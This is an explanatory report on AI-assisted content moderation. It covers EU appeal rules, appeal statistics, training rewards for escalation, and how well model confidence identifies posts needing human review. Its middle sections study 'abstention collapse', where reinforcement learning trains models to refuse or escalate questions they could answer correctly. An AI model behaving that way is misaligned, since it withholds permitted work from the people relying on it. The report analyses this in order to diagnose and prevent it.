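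Appeals by users in the European Union have succeeded at about that rate. Platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed through internal complaint systems, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). If avoiding one error is worth ten reviews, these appeals were well worth hearing, provided most of the reversals were correct. The appeals also averaged more than 200,000 a day, which is a lot of work for very small review teams.

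A working appeals system reduces the number of posts worth escalating. Under the earlier losses of 5 for a missed violation, 1 for a wrongful removal and 0.5 for a review, escalation minimizes expected loss when the probability of violation is between 10% and 50%. Suppose authors appeal at the rates above, reviewers are always right, and restoring a post undoes all the harm of removing it. The average loss from a wrongful removal is then 0.8, because 60% of the time the full loss of 1 remains and 40% of the time the only loss is 0.5 for a review. The average loss from a rightful removal is 0.025, from reviewing the few appeals that fail. Escalation now minimizes expected loss only when the probability of violation is between 10% and 39%.

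If every wronged author appealed, removing doubtful posts would take less reviewer time than escalating them, because reviewers would need to read only the posts whose authors objected. This is the best argument for replacing escalation with appeals, but it holds only if restoring a post undoes the harm of removing it. For example, an announcement of a Saturday protest is of little use if the platform restores it on Monday.

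### What EU law requires of complaint decisions

The EU's Digital Services Act limits how far a platform can automate appeals. Article 20 lets users complain to the platform about moderation decisions, including decisions not to remove a post. Paragraph 6, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires suitably qualified staff to supervise decisions on these complaints and bars the platform from making those decisions "solely on the basis of automated means". The rule covers decisions on complaints, so it doesn't stop a model from making the original moderation decision alone.

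It is less clear whether a person must look at every complaint. The Verfassungsblog article argues that supervising the system as a whole is enough, because Recital 58, part of the law's explanatory preamble, applies "human review" to complaint-handling systems rather than individual complaints. Griffin and Stallman would rather have experts review representative samples in depth than have overloaded staff glance at each case, but they think people who lose their whole account should generally be able to appeal to a person.

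This reading fits the recital better than it fits the wording of paragraph 6. That paragraph covers the reasoned decisions that the platform sends to individual complainants, which suggests that each decision needs more than a model's output. A platform that let a model settle complaints and audited only a sample would be taking a legal risk.

### Why appeals miss harm left up

An author whose post is removed usually notices and has a reason to object. When a moderator wrongly keeps a post, its author has no reason to object, and the people it harms may not know it exists. To appeal, someone has to find the post, report it and then challenge the platform's refusal to remove it. The calculation therefore assumes that nobody appeals against a decision to keep a post. This is why appeals lowered the upper end of the range for escalation from 50% to 39% but left the lower end, where the alternative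 to escalating is keeping the post, at 10%.

Facebook's reported figures suggest that this gap is large. Of every 100 posts its automated systems flagged, about 96 broke the rules and 4 did not. Those 96 were only 52% of all violations, so the systems missed about 89 others. Appeals by authors could correct at most the 4 wrongful flags, and users or staff would have to find the 89 missed violations. These numbers are only a rough guide, because platforms seem to calculate them differently. In data collected by Trujillo and colleagues, TikTok's systems caught 94% of violations and YouTube's caught 0.15% of those in user content.

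Organisations can do some of the searching that individual users don't. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes between users and platforms, reviewed more than 2,100 decisions to leave content up between April 2025 and March 2026. Three civil society organisations brought more than 1,000 of the cases about content left up. The Centre disagreed with 63% of the decisions to leave content up and 52% of the nearly 600 removals it reviewed (*Transparency Report*, 2026). People chose which cases to bring, so these figures are not platforms' overall error rates.

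Some of the missed posts were easy cases. After a Champions League match in March 2026, the nonprofit Vigilia Tech submitted hundreds of disputes about racist content on Instagram, including many comments that compared Black players to monkeys, which Meta's rules forbid. By the time of its report, the Appeals Centre had reviewed 20 of the cases and disagreed with Meta on all of them, but several of the posts were still online. Its decisions are not binding and take 65 days on average, by which time most of a post's eventual viewers have probably seen it.

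Audits can measure how much harm appeals miss, but they are an inefficient way to find individual violations. In the Bluesky test, Llama 4 caught 83% of the violations among random posts, and the published figures imply that only about 4 in every 1,000 posts it left alone broke the policy. Reviewers would have to read well over 200 of those posts to find one violation, so the audit is worthwhile only if it leads to a fix that prevents many similar mistakes. They would find more by focusing on posts with a moderate probability of violation, but a cost threshold would already have escalated most of those.

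## Whether a reward for escalating teaches the intended threshold

Under a three-way reward, a moderator earns the most by deciding when its confidence is above the intended threshold and escalating when it is below. The case for training with such a reward assumes that the model will learn to do this. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, an August 2026 paper by Xujun Che and colleagues, proves that under certain conditions, a reward that would lead a rational agent to the right threshold instead trains a model to abstain on nearly everything, including questions it would almost always get right.

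### Why the training signal fades

Reinforcement learning adjusts each of the model's weights in the direction that raises the average reward, in proportion to how much changing that weight affects the average. This adjustment is called a policy gradient. Because the model learns through these adjustments rather than by working out the best response from the reward rule, it learns very little where a small change in the weights hardly affects the average reward.

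Take a question that the model would get right with probability p. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses L and abstaining earns 0, so answering earns g = p − L(1 − p) on average. Let a be the probability that the model answers at all. It comes from an internal score v through the formula a = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), which turns any number into a probability. The average reward is a × g, and its slope with respect to v is

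a(1 − a) × g.

The factor a(1 − a) is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. A model that almost never answers therefore gets almost no signal to start answering, even on a question where answering would earn a large reward.

Developers often add a penalty for drifting away from the base model, meaning the model before this stage of training. The penalty is a small constant β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. People commonly rely on it to keep training from going to extremes. For a choice between answering and abstaining, adding it makes the total push on v

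a(1 − a) × [g − β(v − v₀)],

where v₀ is the base model's score. The same factor multiplies both terms, so the penalty fades along with the reward signal.

If the base model answers 88% of the time, v₀ is about 2. When the answer probability has fallen to 0.001, v is about −6.9. With β = 0.001, the drift penalty then adds 0.009 to the bracket, in favour of answering. With L = 4.5, a question that the model gets right 30% of the time contributes −2.85, which counts against answering and is more than 300 times as large. The total penalty for abstaining on everything is also only about 0.002 per question.

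Measuring the divergence in the opposite direction would help, because its pull towards answering doesn't fade, but standard training doesn't do this. The pull from a bonus for varied responses, another common safeguard, fades just as the usual penalty's does.

### When a slow signal becomes a collapse

Fading alone only slows learning. If every question had its own score v, training would raise it on questions worth answering and lower it on the rest, and the model would end up close to the right threshold. Che and colleagues show that a collapse needs three further conditions:

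- Answering every question loses score on average, because the model's average accuracy is below the threshold.
- Questions share parameters, so a push from one question also moves the score on others, and the signal that separates easy questions from hard ones has a limited range.
- Abstaining is a discrete action that the model takes instead of answering.

Removing any of these prevents the collapse in the class of models they analyse.

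Suppose a model gets 25% of answers right on four-fifths of the training questions and 95% on the rest. With L = 4.5, the threshold is 0.82, so the model should answer only the easy fifth, which would earn an average of 0.145 per question across the whole set. Answering everything loses 2.36 per question. Early in training, the model answers nearly everything, so the hard questions dominate the average gradient and push the model away from answering. Because the parameters are shared, this also makes the model less likely to answer easy questions. Once the probability of answering those is near zero, they contribute almost no gradient towards answering.

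As the model stops answering, its average reward rises from −2.36 towards 0, so the training curve looks like steady progress. The distance from 0 shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to training time. A team has to track the answer rate separately to catch the problem.

A model that has collapsed into answering very few questions can recover. The answers it still gives shift towards questions it knows, until answering gains more reward than it loses. But the time this takes grows exponentially with how sharply the model has to separate questions it knows from those it doesn't. In one simulation, the best policy answered 46.9% of questions, but the trained model still answered none at the end of the run.

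### Collapse and recovery in Qwen2.5

Che and colleagues then trained real models on short factual questions. The model answered correctly 15% to 35% of the time on four-fifths of the questions, and at least 90% of the time on the rest. Each response had to begin with the symbol "answer" or "refuse", so they could directly read the model's probability of answering. They tracked this probability on 500 easy questions held out from training, and forced the model to answer each of those questions 256 times to check that it could still answer them correctly.

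The table gives the median answer probability on the easy questions. In the control runs, the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions and kept everything else the same, including the drift penalty.

| Model and training | Before | After 10 steps | After 8,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, full reward (three runs) | 1.000 | 0.004 to 0.008 | Below 0.00002 |
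| 1.5 billion parameters, control (three runs) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 7 billion parameters, full reward (one run) | 0.56 | Near 0 | 1.0 |
| 7 billion parameters, control (one run) | 0.56 | 0.93 | 1.000 |

When forced to answer, the smaller model still got 94% to 97% of the easy questions right throughout. It had stopped answering questions it could get right, and the control runs show that the reward signal from the hard questions caused this. At the end of training, the reward gradient on a fixed batch of questions was 0 in the collapsed model and 108 in the control. The drift penalty's gradient had also fallen almost to 0, as the theory predicts.

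Even before training, the larger model answered only about half of the questions it could answer. During training, its probability of answering these questions stayed near 1 in 10,000 for roughly 6,000 steps and recovered some time between steps 6,310 and 7,943. By the end, the median probability was 1.0 but the average was 0.65, so the model still often refused questions it could answer. Few teams would train for that long. Pan and colleagues, for example, trained their abstaining model for 20 steps.

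These experiments show that the collapse can happen in a full language model, but not how often it happens in ordinary training. The researchers built the question mix to meet the accuracy condition, and both models come from the same family. They also required the models to abstain with a single symbol and didn't test free-text refusals. A moderator's verdict field is more like that single symbol than a free-text refusal is, although Meta's moderators write out their reasoning before they fill in the field.

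### How group normalisation erases the penalty

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which was used to train the Meta and Xiaohongshu moderators, adds a different problem because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When a model rarely answers, a group of eight responses usually contains at most one answer. The table shows how GRPO scores a single answer when the other seven responses abstain and receive a reward of 0.

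| The one answer | Reward | Group average | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 |
| Wrong, penalty of 1 | −1 | −0.125 | 0.33 | −2.65 |
| Wrong, penalty of 4.5 | −4.5 | −0.56 | 1.49 | −2.65 |

Where answers are rare, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty. An answer with probability p of being correct then gets an average score of 2.65 × (2p − 1), so training rewards the model for answering whenever p is above 0.5. This happens even if the team set a penalty of 4.5, intending a threshold of 0.82.

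Training preserves the intended threshold when the model answers often. On questions with p between 0.5 and 0.82, it therefore discourages answering when the model answers often and encourages it when the model answers rarely. If each such question had its own score, the answer rate would settle at around one answer per group. The group size, which engineers usually choose with computing costs in mind, would then determine how often the model answers these questions.

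Che and colleagues checked this by training only a small decision layer on top of a frozen model. As predicted, changing the penalty did not affect the push where answers were rare. Their full-model runs used a method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so normalisation can't explain the collapse in those runs. Removing the division restores the designed penalty, but the training signal still fades. Some teams discard groups in which every response earns the same reward and sample new ones, but the collapse goes just as far for the same number of sampled responses.

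The erased penalty would affect a moderator differently from a question-answering model, because a calibrated moderator with only two verdicts is right at least half the time on every post. GRPO would therefore push it towards deciding where verdicts are rare. The moderator would be unlikely to stop deciding altogether, since that would require training posts on which it is wrong more often than right. But on posts it should escalate, it might settle at around one verdict in eight responses, so whether such a post reached a reviewer would depend partly on chance.

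### Why some trained models kept answering

Wei and colleagues trained models with rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, and the models made fewer errors without collapsing. The penalty of 1 already puts the threshold at 0.5, so group normalisation has no higher threshold to erase. In their main test, with retrieved documents in the prompt, about 53% of Llama's attempts were right before training. Answering every question would therefore have earned a slightly positive reward on average, so the accuracy condition for a collapse wasn't met.

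The condition also matches what Jha and colleagues found when they varied the reward for "I don't know". A reward of 0.3 for abstaining set the threshold at 0.65. Granite, which was right on 48% of its attempts before training, stopped answering altogether, while Qwen, which was right on 71%, still answered more than half of the questions. Two models are too few to rule out other explanations, such as Granite's smaller size.

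One of Wei and colleagues' results fits less well. Without retrieved documents, Qwen2.5 7B was right on only 39% of its attempts before training, well below the threshold of 0.5. After training it was much more cautious and abstained on about two-thirds of questions, but it still answered 24.9% of all questions correctly and 8.7% incorrectly. Low average accuracy therefore seems to make a collapse possible but not certain. A model that quickly learns to separate easy questions from hard ones may avoid it.

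### Training the confidence and leaving the threshold for later

Che and colleagues propose to fix this by taking abstention out of training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence s, and the operator applies the threshold afterwards. The reward is a bonus of w for a right answer, minus the squared gap between the confidence and the outcome. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to s is 2(p − s), where p is the probability that the answer is right. It depends only on the gap between p and s, so it doesn't shrink when the model is unsure.

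This is the compulsory verdict with a Brier score, and Damani and colleagues used it with w = 1. Che and colleagues argue that w must be greater than 1. When the model states its confidence honestly, the average reward is wp − p(1 − p). The table shows how much a model gains by becoming more accurate.

| Bonus w | Gain from raising accuracy from 0% to 10% | Gain from raising accuracy from 40% to 50% |
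|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.09 | −0.01 |
| 1 | +0.01 | +0.09 |
| 2 | +0.11 | +0.19 |

Without a bonus, a model that gets a question right less than half the time gains by getting it right even less often, because consistent failure is easy to predict. With a bonus of 1, the incentive to improve disappears as accuracy approaches zero, while any larger bonus keeps it positive at every level of accuracy. For a moderator with two verdicts, this matters mainly on posts it consistently misjudges, since a bonus of 1 already gives a strong incentive on posts it judges correctly half the time.

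With w = 2, the models did not collapse. The smaller model's coverage rose from 0.47 to about 0.8 over 8,000 steps, and its accuracy rose from 0.43 to 0.69. In a single run, the larger model ended with coverage of 0.98 and accuracy of 0.94.

The evidence that the model's confidence is reliable is weaker. The smaller model's Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22 (lower is better), but if that score covers the same questions as the accuracy figure, stating 69% every time would have scored 0.21. The confidence also came from a small added layer that took the model's internal state after the question as input, so these runs don't show that a model can learn to write down a reliable confidence this way.

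The Brier score also has to apply to the whole range of confidence. The researchers tested this by simulating a constant reward below a threshold of 0.75. The signal vanished in that range, and the reported confidence drifted up to 0.7499. With a stronger drift penalty, the reported confidence ended above the threshold, and the model answered questions on which it should have abstained.

### Repairs that keep abstention as an action

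Other researchers have kept abstention in training and changed its reward. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions, with rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Before training, only about 41% of the model's attempts were right. With a batch size of 64, it soon abstained on every question, which the researchers call the "abstention trap".

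They trace it to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. In a group of six wrong answers and two abstentions, GRPO gives each abstention a score of +1.73 whether abstaining earns 0 or −0.9, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap between the rewards for abstaining and answering wrongly. Slightly lowering the reward for abstaining therefore doesn't reduce how strongly these groups push the model to abstain.

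Their solution makes the reward depend on the whole group of eight responses. If at least one is right, a right answer earns 1, and wrong answers and abstentions both lose 1. If none is right, an abstention earns 1 and a wrong answer loses 1. For the first half of training, half of the questions instead use a plain reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so that the model improves its answers before it learns to withhold them. When all the questions in the first half of training used the plain reward, the model stopped abstaining, and it never started again because there were no abstentions left to reward.

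Each cell gives the percentages of right answers, abstentions and wrong answers on the NaturalQuestions test.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 / 6.0 / 55.3 | 23.0 / 32.5 / 44.5 |
| Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 | 34.9 / 53.6 / 11.5 | 11.9 / 83.0 / 5.1 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 40.6 / 16.7 | 26.3 / 49.5 / 24.2 |

Training with KARL produces more right answers than training with the fixed reward, but also more wrong ones. Gao and colleagues prefer KARL because it scores higher on a reliability measure from earlier research. A platform that counts errors heavily would prefer the fixed reward. If a wrong verdict loses 4 points and an escalation earns 0.5, as in the earlier examples, the fixed reward scores about +16 per hundred questions on Llama and KARL scores about −4. On Qwen, the fixed reward scores about +33 and KARL about −46.

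The test for "at least one right response" also fails when there are only two possible verdicts. A moderator that guesses by coin toss will be right at least once in 255 out of 256 groups of eight responses, so escalating would almost always lose 1. If the other seven responses all give verdicts, escalating has the higher expected reward only when p, the chance that a verdict is right, is below about 0.2. For a calibrated moderator choosing the likelier of two verdicts, p is never below 0.5, so this reward would teach it never to escalate. A version for moderation would have to use the share of right verdicts instead, but eight responses are too few to tell 85% from 95%.

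TIAR, the method of Pan and colleagues, adjusts the score for abstaining according to the share of attempted answers that were right. After GRPO has scored the group, TIAR adds 1 − 2p̂ to the score of each abstention, where p̂ is that share. In a group with two right answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions, p̂ is one-third and the score of each abstention rises from 0.30 to 0.63. The order matters because when the researchers put the adjustment into the reward itself, it raised the group average on hard questions and so reduced the credit for right answers. Average accuracy was then 0.76 percentage points lower than with the fixed reward.

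TIAR is unlikely to fix a model that has already collapsed. It changes only the scores of abstentions, and when the answer probability is 0.001, changing those scores hardly affects the model. If all eight responses abstain, it makes no adjustment. The size of its benefit is also uncertain. On one dataset of questions whose answers change over time, accuracy was 54% with no adjustment, 37% with 0.3 times the full adjustment, and 56% with 0.5 times. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the erratic pattern suggests that chance plays a large part.

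### When moderation data would meet the condition

In moderation, the accuracy condition means that answering everything loses score when sending every training post to a reviewer would cost less than letting the moderator decide them all. This happens when the cost of an error, measured in reviews, is greater than 1 divided by the moderator's error rate. The last column expresses this limit as a penalty L, where a right verdict earns 1 and an escalation earns 0.

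| Moderator's accuracy on the training posts | Cost of an error, in reviews | Penalty L |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Above 2.5 | Above 1.5 |
| 85% | Above 6.7 | Above 5.7 |
| 95% | Above 20 | Above 19 |
| 99% | Above 100 | Above 99 |

A moderator that is right 85% of the time would be safe with a penalty of 4 if escalating earned nothing. But the reward in the earlier examples meets the condition because it also gives 0.5 for an escalation, which makes an error as bad as ten reviews and raises the threshold to 0.9.

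On random traffic, where most posts are easy, few platforms would meet it. Training sets are more likely to meet it, because teams often select hard posts for them. Liu and colleagues had a model judge each of 677 training posts six times. It was right every time on 566 posts, wrong every time on 76, and inconsistent on 61 (the published counts add up to slightly more than 677). If it was right half the time on the inconsistent posts, its overall accuracy was about 85%. Training on those 61 posts alone worked as well as training on the full set, with an F1 score of 0.88 against 0.87, so the researchers recommend selecting posts this way.

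That is good advice for a moderator that must always give a verdict. The same moderator would be right on about half of the split posts, so if it could escalate, the condition would hold whenever an error cost more than two reviews. *BLM-Guard* collects advertisements that its model misjudges in all four attempts. On those alone, almost any penalty would meet the condition, and group normalisation would push the model further towards escalating. A drift penalty offers little protection, and Meta's moderators were trained without one because that gave better results.

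Training only on easy posts causes the opposite problem, too little escalation. When Gao and colleagues trained a model on questions it already got right about 90% of the time, it abstained on only 0.5% of the test questions and got 51% wrong. A team therefore needs enough hard posts to teach escalation, but not so many that average accuracy falls below the threshold. If the moderator is right on 99% of easy posts and 60% of hard ones, and the threshold is 0.9, hard posts should make up less than about 23% of the training set.

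### An experiment that would settle the question

Nobody has tested for this collapse in a moderator. A team could do so with posts on which several trained reviewers agree, so that label errors don't distort the result. Half of the posts would come from a group that the moderator judges correctly 98% of the time, and half from a group that it judges correctly 62% of the time, for an average accuracy of 80%.

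The team would train one set of moderators with errors penalized three times as heavily as reviews, and a second set with errors penalized ten times as heavily. The thresholds would be 0.67 and 0.90, so in both sets the best policy is to decide the easy posts and escalate the hard ones. The average accuracy of 80% is above the first threshold but below the second. If the theory carries over, the verdict rate on easy posts should stay high in the first set and fall sharply in the second. As in the Qwen experiments, a control run without the reward signal from hard posts would show whether those posts caused the drop.

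Each set should include training runs with and without division by the standard deviation. With the division, the number of verdicts should recover on easy posts and settle at around one per group on hard posts. Without it, the number should approach zero on both. The team should repeat each run several times, continue some for thousands of steps, and test both moderators that write their reasoning first and moderators that give the verdict immediately.

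A third group of moderators would have to give a verdict on every post and state their confidence, and the team would apply the threshold afterwards. If moderators trained with the three-way reward still decide easy posts at both error penalties, the collapse is not a reason to avoid that reward in moderation. The choice between the two methods would then depend on which leaves fewer errors for the same number of reviews.

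## Whether a model's confidence finds the cases that need a person

A confidence threshold sends a post to a human reviewer when the model's confidence is low, so it helps only if confidence is low on the posts that need review. A post may need review because its decision risk (the expected loss from the best automatic verdict) is high, or because informed people disagree about it. Low confidence could indicate either, both or neither.

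Classifiers make more errors on posts that human labellers disagree about. *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (2025) cites earlier results on tweets that five people each labelled as offensive or not. Classifiers had an F1 score of about 0.91 against the majority label when all five agreed, and 0.62 when they split three to two. A better classifier could not eliminate all of that drop, because a new panel would sometimes reach a different majority on closely split tweets.

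### An audit of 142,658 comments

*Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, October 2026) audited confidence against both aims, using 142,658 comments from Civil Comments, a public dataset that records what share of raters called each comment toxic. Most of the comments came from a sample chosen to include many on which raters had split. Yadav counted a comment as disputed if it was in the quarter on which raters were most evenly split.

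Yadav used a commercial "System One" model, a type that returns probabilities instead of text. It cost 0.0025 cents per comment. Yadav sent each comment with ten yes-or-no questions, mainly whether the comment was toxic, and measured the model's confidence as the distance between that answer's probability and 0.5. Six other questions asked about severe toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults, attacks on identity and sexual content. Yadav averaged the entropy of these six answers, which is high when several of their probabilities are near 0.5.

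Using the model's low confidence to find disputed comments worked no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.46. Using the six sub-questions raised the AUROC to 0.75, compared with 0.70 for a simple word-based classifier trained on the same dataset. The model gave a 96% probability of toxicity to "Thank you for clearly demonstrating your lack of a functioning brain", which only 59% of raters called toxic.

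The choice of sub-questions mattered a lot. Uncertainty about whether a comment was sarcastic, used coded language or targeted a person scored only 0.52. Every set of three from the six toxicity questions scored higher, so the number of questions can't explain the difference. But those six questions copy the categories that the dataset's raters used, an advantage that a platform's questions might not have.

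### Why confidence did better at reducing cost

Yadav then ranked comments for escalation to reduce expected loss, using the losses from the earlier unequal-error example: 5 for a missed violation, 1 for a wrongful removal and 0.5 for a review. The share of raters who called a comment toxic served as its probability of violation. The risk-coverage curve plots expected loss against the share of comments decided automatically. The table gives the area under this curve, where lower is better.

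| Ranking used for escalation | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Oracle (best possible ranking) | 0.417 |
| Confidence | 0.504 |
| Decision risk, after recalibration | 0.505 |
| Uncertainty across the six sub-questions | 0.542 |
| Random | 0.546 |
| Confidence, after recalibration | 0.554 |

The sub-questions now did hardly better than chance. They pick out comments on which raters split evenly. Removing such a comment has an expected loss of 0.5, the same as the loss assigned to a review, so sending it to a reviewer doesn't reduce the expected loss. Confidence did better, but closed only about a third of the gap between random choice and the oracle.

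Ranking by confidence did better largely because the model was miscalibrated. It overestimated toxicity so much that a predicted probability of 0.5 corresponded to a calibrated probability of only 0.24. At 0.24, the expected loss is 1.20 for keeping the comment and 0.76 for removing it, so a review reduces the expected loss by 0.26. The comments on which the model seemed least sure therefore happened to have calibrated probabilities near 1/6, where a review reduces the loss most. After Yadav corrected the probabilities, low confidence meant a calibrated probability near 0.5, and ranking by confidence became worse than random.

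Ranking by decision risk gives almost the same result here without relying on that coincidence. The platform escalates the posts with the highest decision risk first. When the losses change, it recalculates the risks from the same probabilities.

This rule needs calibrated probabilities. Hu's temperature correction keeps posts in the same order by confidence but can reverse their order by decision risk. Suppose a model gives two posts violation probabilities of 5% and 60%. Their decision risks are 0.25 and 0.40, so the rule escalates neither. With a temperature of 2.7, Hu's value for OLMo 2, the probabilities become 25% and 54% and the decision risks become 0.75 and 0.46, so the rule escalates only the first post.

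Yadav also tried 15 combinations of losses. Confidence beat the sub-questions in 12, including every combination in which the loss for a missed violation was at least three times the loss for a wrongful removal. However, five of the 15 set the loss for a review at 1. If a wrongful removal also had a loss of 1, no review in those five could prevent more loss than it added.

The two aims conflict because the losses are unequal. In this audit, disagreement and decision risk both depend only on the share of raters who called a comment toxic. Disagreement peaks when that share is 50%, and decision risk peaks when it is about 17%. With equal losses, both would peak at 50%. The dataset has no right answer apart from the raters' votes, so it can't be used to test whether confidence finds posts that the model gets wrong even though the policy clearly settles them.

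### Other datasets and other models

The sub-questions' advantage disappeared on 7,599 comments from a hate-speech dataset. The model still distinguished hateful comments from others fairly well (AUROC 0.81), but uncertainty across the same six questions found disputed comments with an AUROC of only 0.52. Yadav argues that questions about kinds of toxicity don't match what people dispute about hate speech. That fits the poor result for sarcasm and coded language, but the audit didn't test questions written for hate speech. Disputes in this dataset can be detected, since Reasoning Trace Divergence Analysis scored 0.72 on 1,000 of its posts.

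Sub-questions don't help every model find disputed comments. On 435 Civil Comments posts that several systems scored, they raised the AUROC for disputed comments from 0.58 to 0.66 for the open language model gpt-oss-120b. For Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, the AUROC was higher with its own confidence (0.75) than with sub-questions (0.68). Perspective was trained on this dataset, so it may have learned where these raters tend to disagree.

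Yadav also compared the System One model with 14 frontier models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on 56 comments. The frontier models' AUROC for telling toxic comments from others ranged from 0.84 to 0.91, compared with 0.83 for the System One model, and only one frontier model was significantly better. The sample is too small to show much. With 33 toxic comments and 23 others, a score of 0.83 has a standard error of about 0.05, so the true value could plausibly be from 0.72 to 0.94, a range that includes all 14 frontier scores. The comparison also covered only accuracy and calibration, so it can't show whether a frontier model's confidence can be used to find disputed posts.

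### How much misplaced confidence can cost

In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (August 2026), Shaikh proves a limit on how much harm errors in the confidence estimate can do. The paper studies a small model that can hand a task to a larger one, but the decision has the same form as escalating a post to a human reviewer.

With the earlier losses of 10 for an error and 1 for a review, the threshold is 0.90. Suppose a moderator states 97% confidence in a verdict whose true chance of being right is 60%. Accepting the verdict has an expected loss of 4, which is 3 more than a review. That excess is 10 times the distance from the true probability to the threshold. Misplaced confidence changes the decision only when the threshold lies between the true and the stated probability, so this distance can never exceed the gap between the two. Averaged over all posts,

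excess cost ≤ c_mis × average gap between stated and true probability.

In the example, the gap is 0.37, so the bound is 3.7.

The bound in this form holds only if the threshold is at the break-even point. In Shaikh's counterexample, an error costs 1, handing over costs 0.15 and the larger model is right 90% of the time, which puts the break-even point at 0.75. If the small model instead uses a threshold of 0.5 and states a confidence of 0.51 when its true chance of success is 0.49, it answers rather than handing over. That overstatement of 0.02 raises the expected cost by 0.26, from 0.25 to 0.51.

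The gap can be large even when the average calibration error is low. Suppose a wrong verdict has a loss of 10 and a review has a loss of 1. A moderator states 92% confidence in every verdict, but half of its verdicts have a 99% chance of being right and the other half have an 85% chance. Its calibration error is zero, yet it accepts its verdicts on the hard posts at an expected loss of 1.5 each, when sending them to review would have a loss of 1. Shaikh therefore recommends judging a model by its Brier score instead.

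In a simulation, Shaikh gave the small model a 60% success rate and made some of its failures produce the same signals as its successes. When 30% of the failures did so, overall accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The share of tasks handed over also fell, from 47% to 37%, because fewer of the failures triggered a handover.

Better calibration would not have caught these failures, although Shaikh treats them as evidence that calibration is important. Out of every 100 tasks, 60 are successes and 12 are failures that look just like them. A perfectly calibrated model would assign about 83% confidence to all 72, which is above the break-even point of 75%, so it would still hand none of them to a person. The model would need new information to tell the failures from the successes. The same problem arises when a moderation model has no information about the antisemitic meaning of the juice-box emoji,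 because it can't distinguish a post that uses that meaning from a harmless mention of juice.

### Guard models

Guard models are language models trained to flag unsafe chatbot prompts and responses. Hu found that four of them were better calibrated on average than six general models. On benchmarks that did not overlap with the guards' training data, the guards had an average calibration error of 0.13, compared with 0.205 for the general models. Some of these guards did much worse in Yadav's audit.

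| Guard model | Calibration error, Hu | Calibration error, Yadav | AUROC for toxicity, Yadav |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 0.092 | 0.277 | 0.72 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.155 | 0.433 | 0.57 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.178 | 0.165 | 0.82 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | – | 0.123 | 0.59 |

The two calibration columns aren't strictly comparable, because Yadav's audit measures calibration against the share of raters, while Hu's benchmark measures it against a single label. Hu's figure for WildGuard also includes a benchmark that overlaps with WildGuard's training data. Still, a platform shouldn't assume that a guard's calibration on chatbot safety tests will carry over to arguments between users. Granite Guardian has the lowest calibration error on Civil Comments but is barely better than chance at recognising toxicity, so its probabilities would do little to help choose posts for review.

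*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) traces overconfidence in guards partly to training them only to output "safe" or "unsafe", since a guard trained this way can rely on a few alarming words. When the researchers revealed prompts gradually, several guards jumped to near-certainty at a phrase such as "credit card details", even when the rest of the prompt made it harmless. Their model, LLaDA-Guard, instead hides parts of the text and measures how well it can reconstruct them under each label. The difference between the two scores gives the probability that the text is unsafe.

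LLaDA-Guard had a lower average calibration error than Qwen3Guard (0.088 compared with 0.138) and made fewer errors with over 90% confidence. But the largest Qwen3Guard model was slightly better at ranking unsafe texts above safe ones. Lek and colleagues didn't test which model's confidence would be better for selecting cases for human review.

### Reasoning and confidence

Reasoning before the verdict makes a moderation model more accurate but can make its confidence less useful. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to classify text as safe or unsafe. They set the threshold for flagging text so that the model wrongly flagged at most 1% of safe texts. Under that limit, the model caught 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning but only 13.8% with reasoning.

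The cause is the clustering of scores near 0 and 1 that Liu and colleagues saw at Meta. Chegini and colleagues show how it develops by measuring the model's probability after each word of its reasoning. In one case, the probability that a safe message was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned toward the wrong verdict. When confidence is near-certain for both right and wrong verdicts, no threshold separates them well. Combining the scores from runs with and without reasoning kept most of the benefits of both, but required a second run.

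### Asking how people would vote

A platform can try to find disputed posts by having the model predict disagreement directly. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) had models predict what share of people would apply a label to texts, including hate speech. On texts where at least a third of annotators dissented, models trained to reason on problems with one right answer beat their ordinary counterparts in only 18% of comparisons. In a small sample, these reasoning models mostly reasoned as if everyone would apply the guidelines in the same way.

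Training on labels from several people per post helps a model predict how much people will disagree. On a random sample of hate-speech posts, a small classifier trained on annotators' votes predicted the amount of disagreement with a correlation of 0.55, while the best language model reached 0.46. On the most divided posts, however, the language models predicted the split more accurately on average.

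Disagreement among different models can also help identify texts that divide people. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that language models disagree with one another much more on such texts. A single model's uncertainty is a weaker guide. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) finds that in moderation datasets this uncertainty only partly reflects human disagreement, and that the link is weaker where models more often choose labels no annotator chose. The link is also limited on images, where *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) reports correlations of only 0.24 to 0.55.

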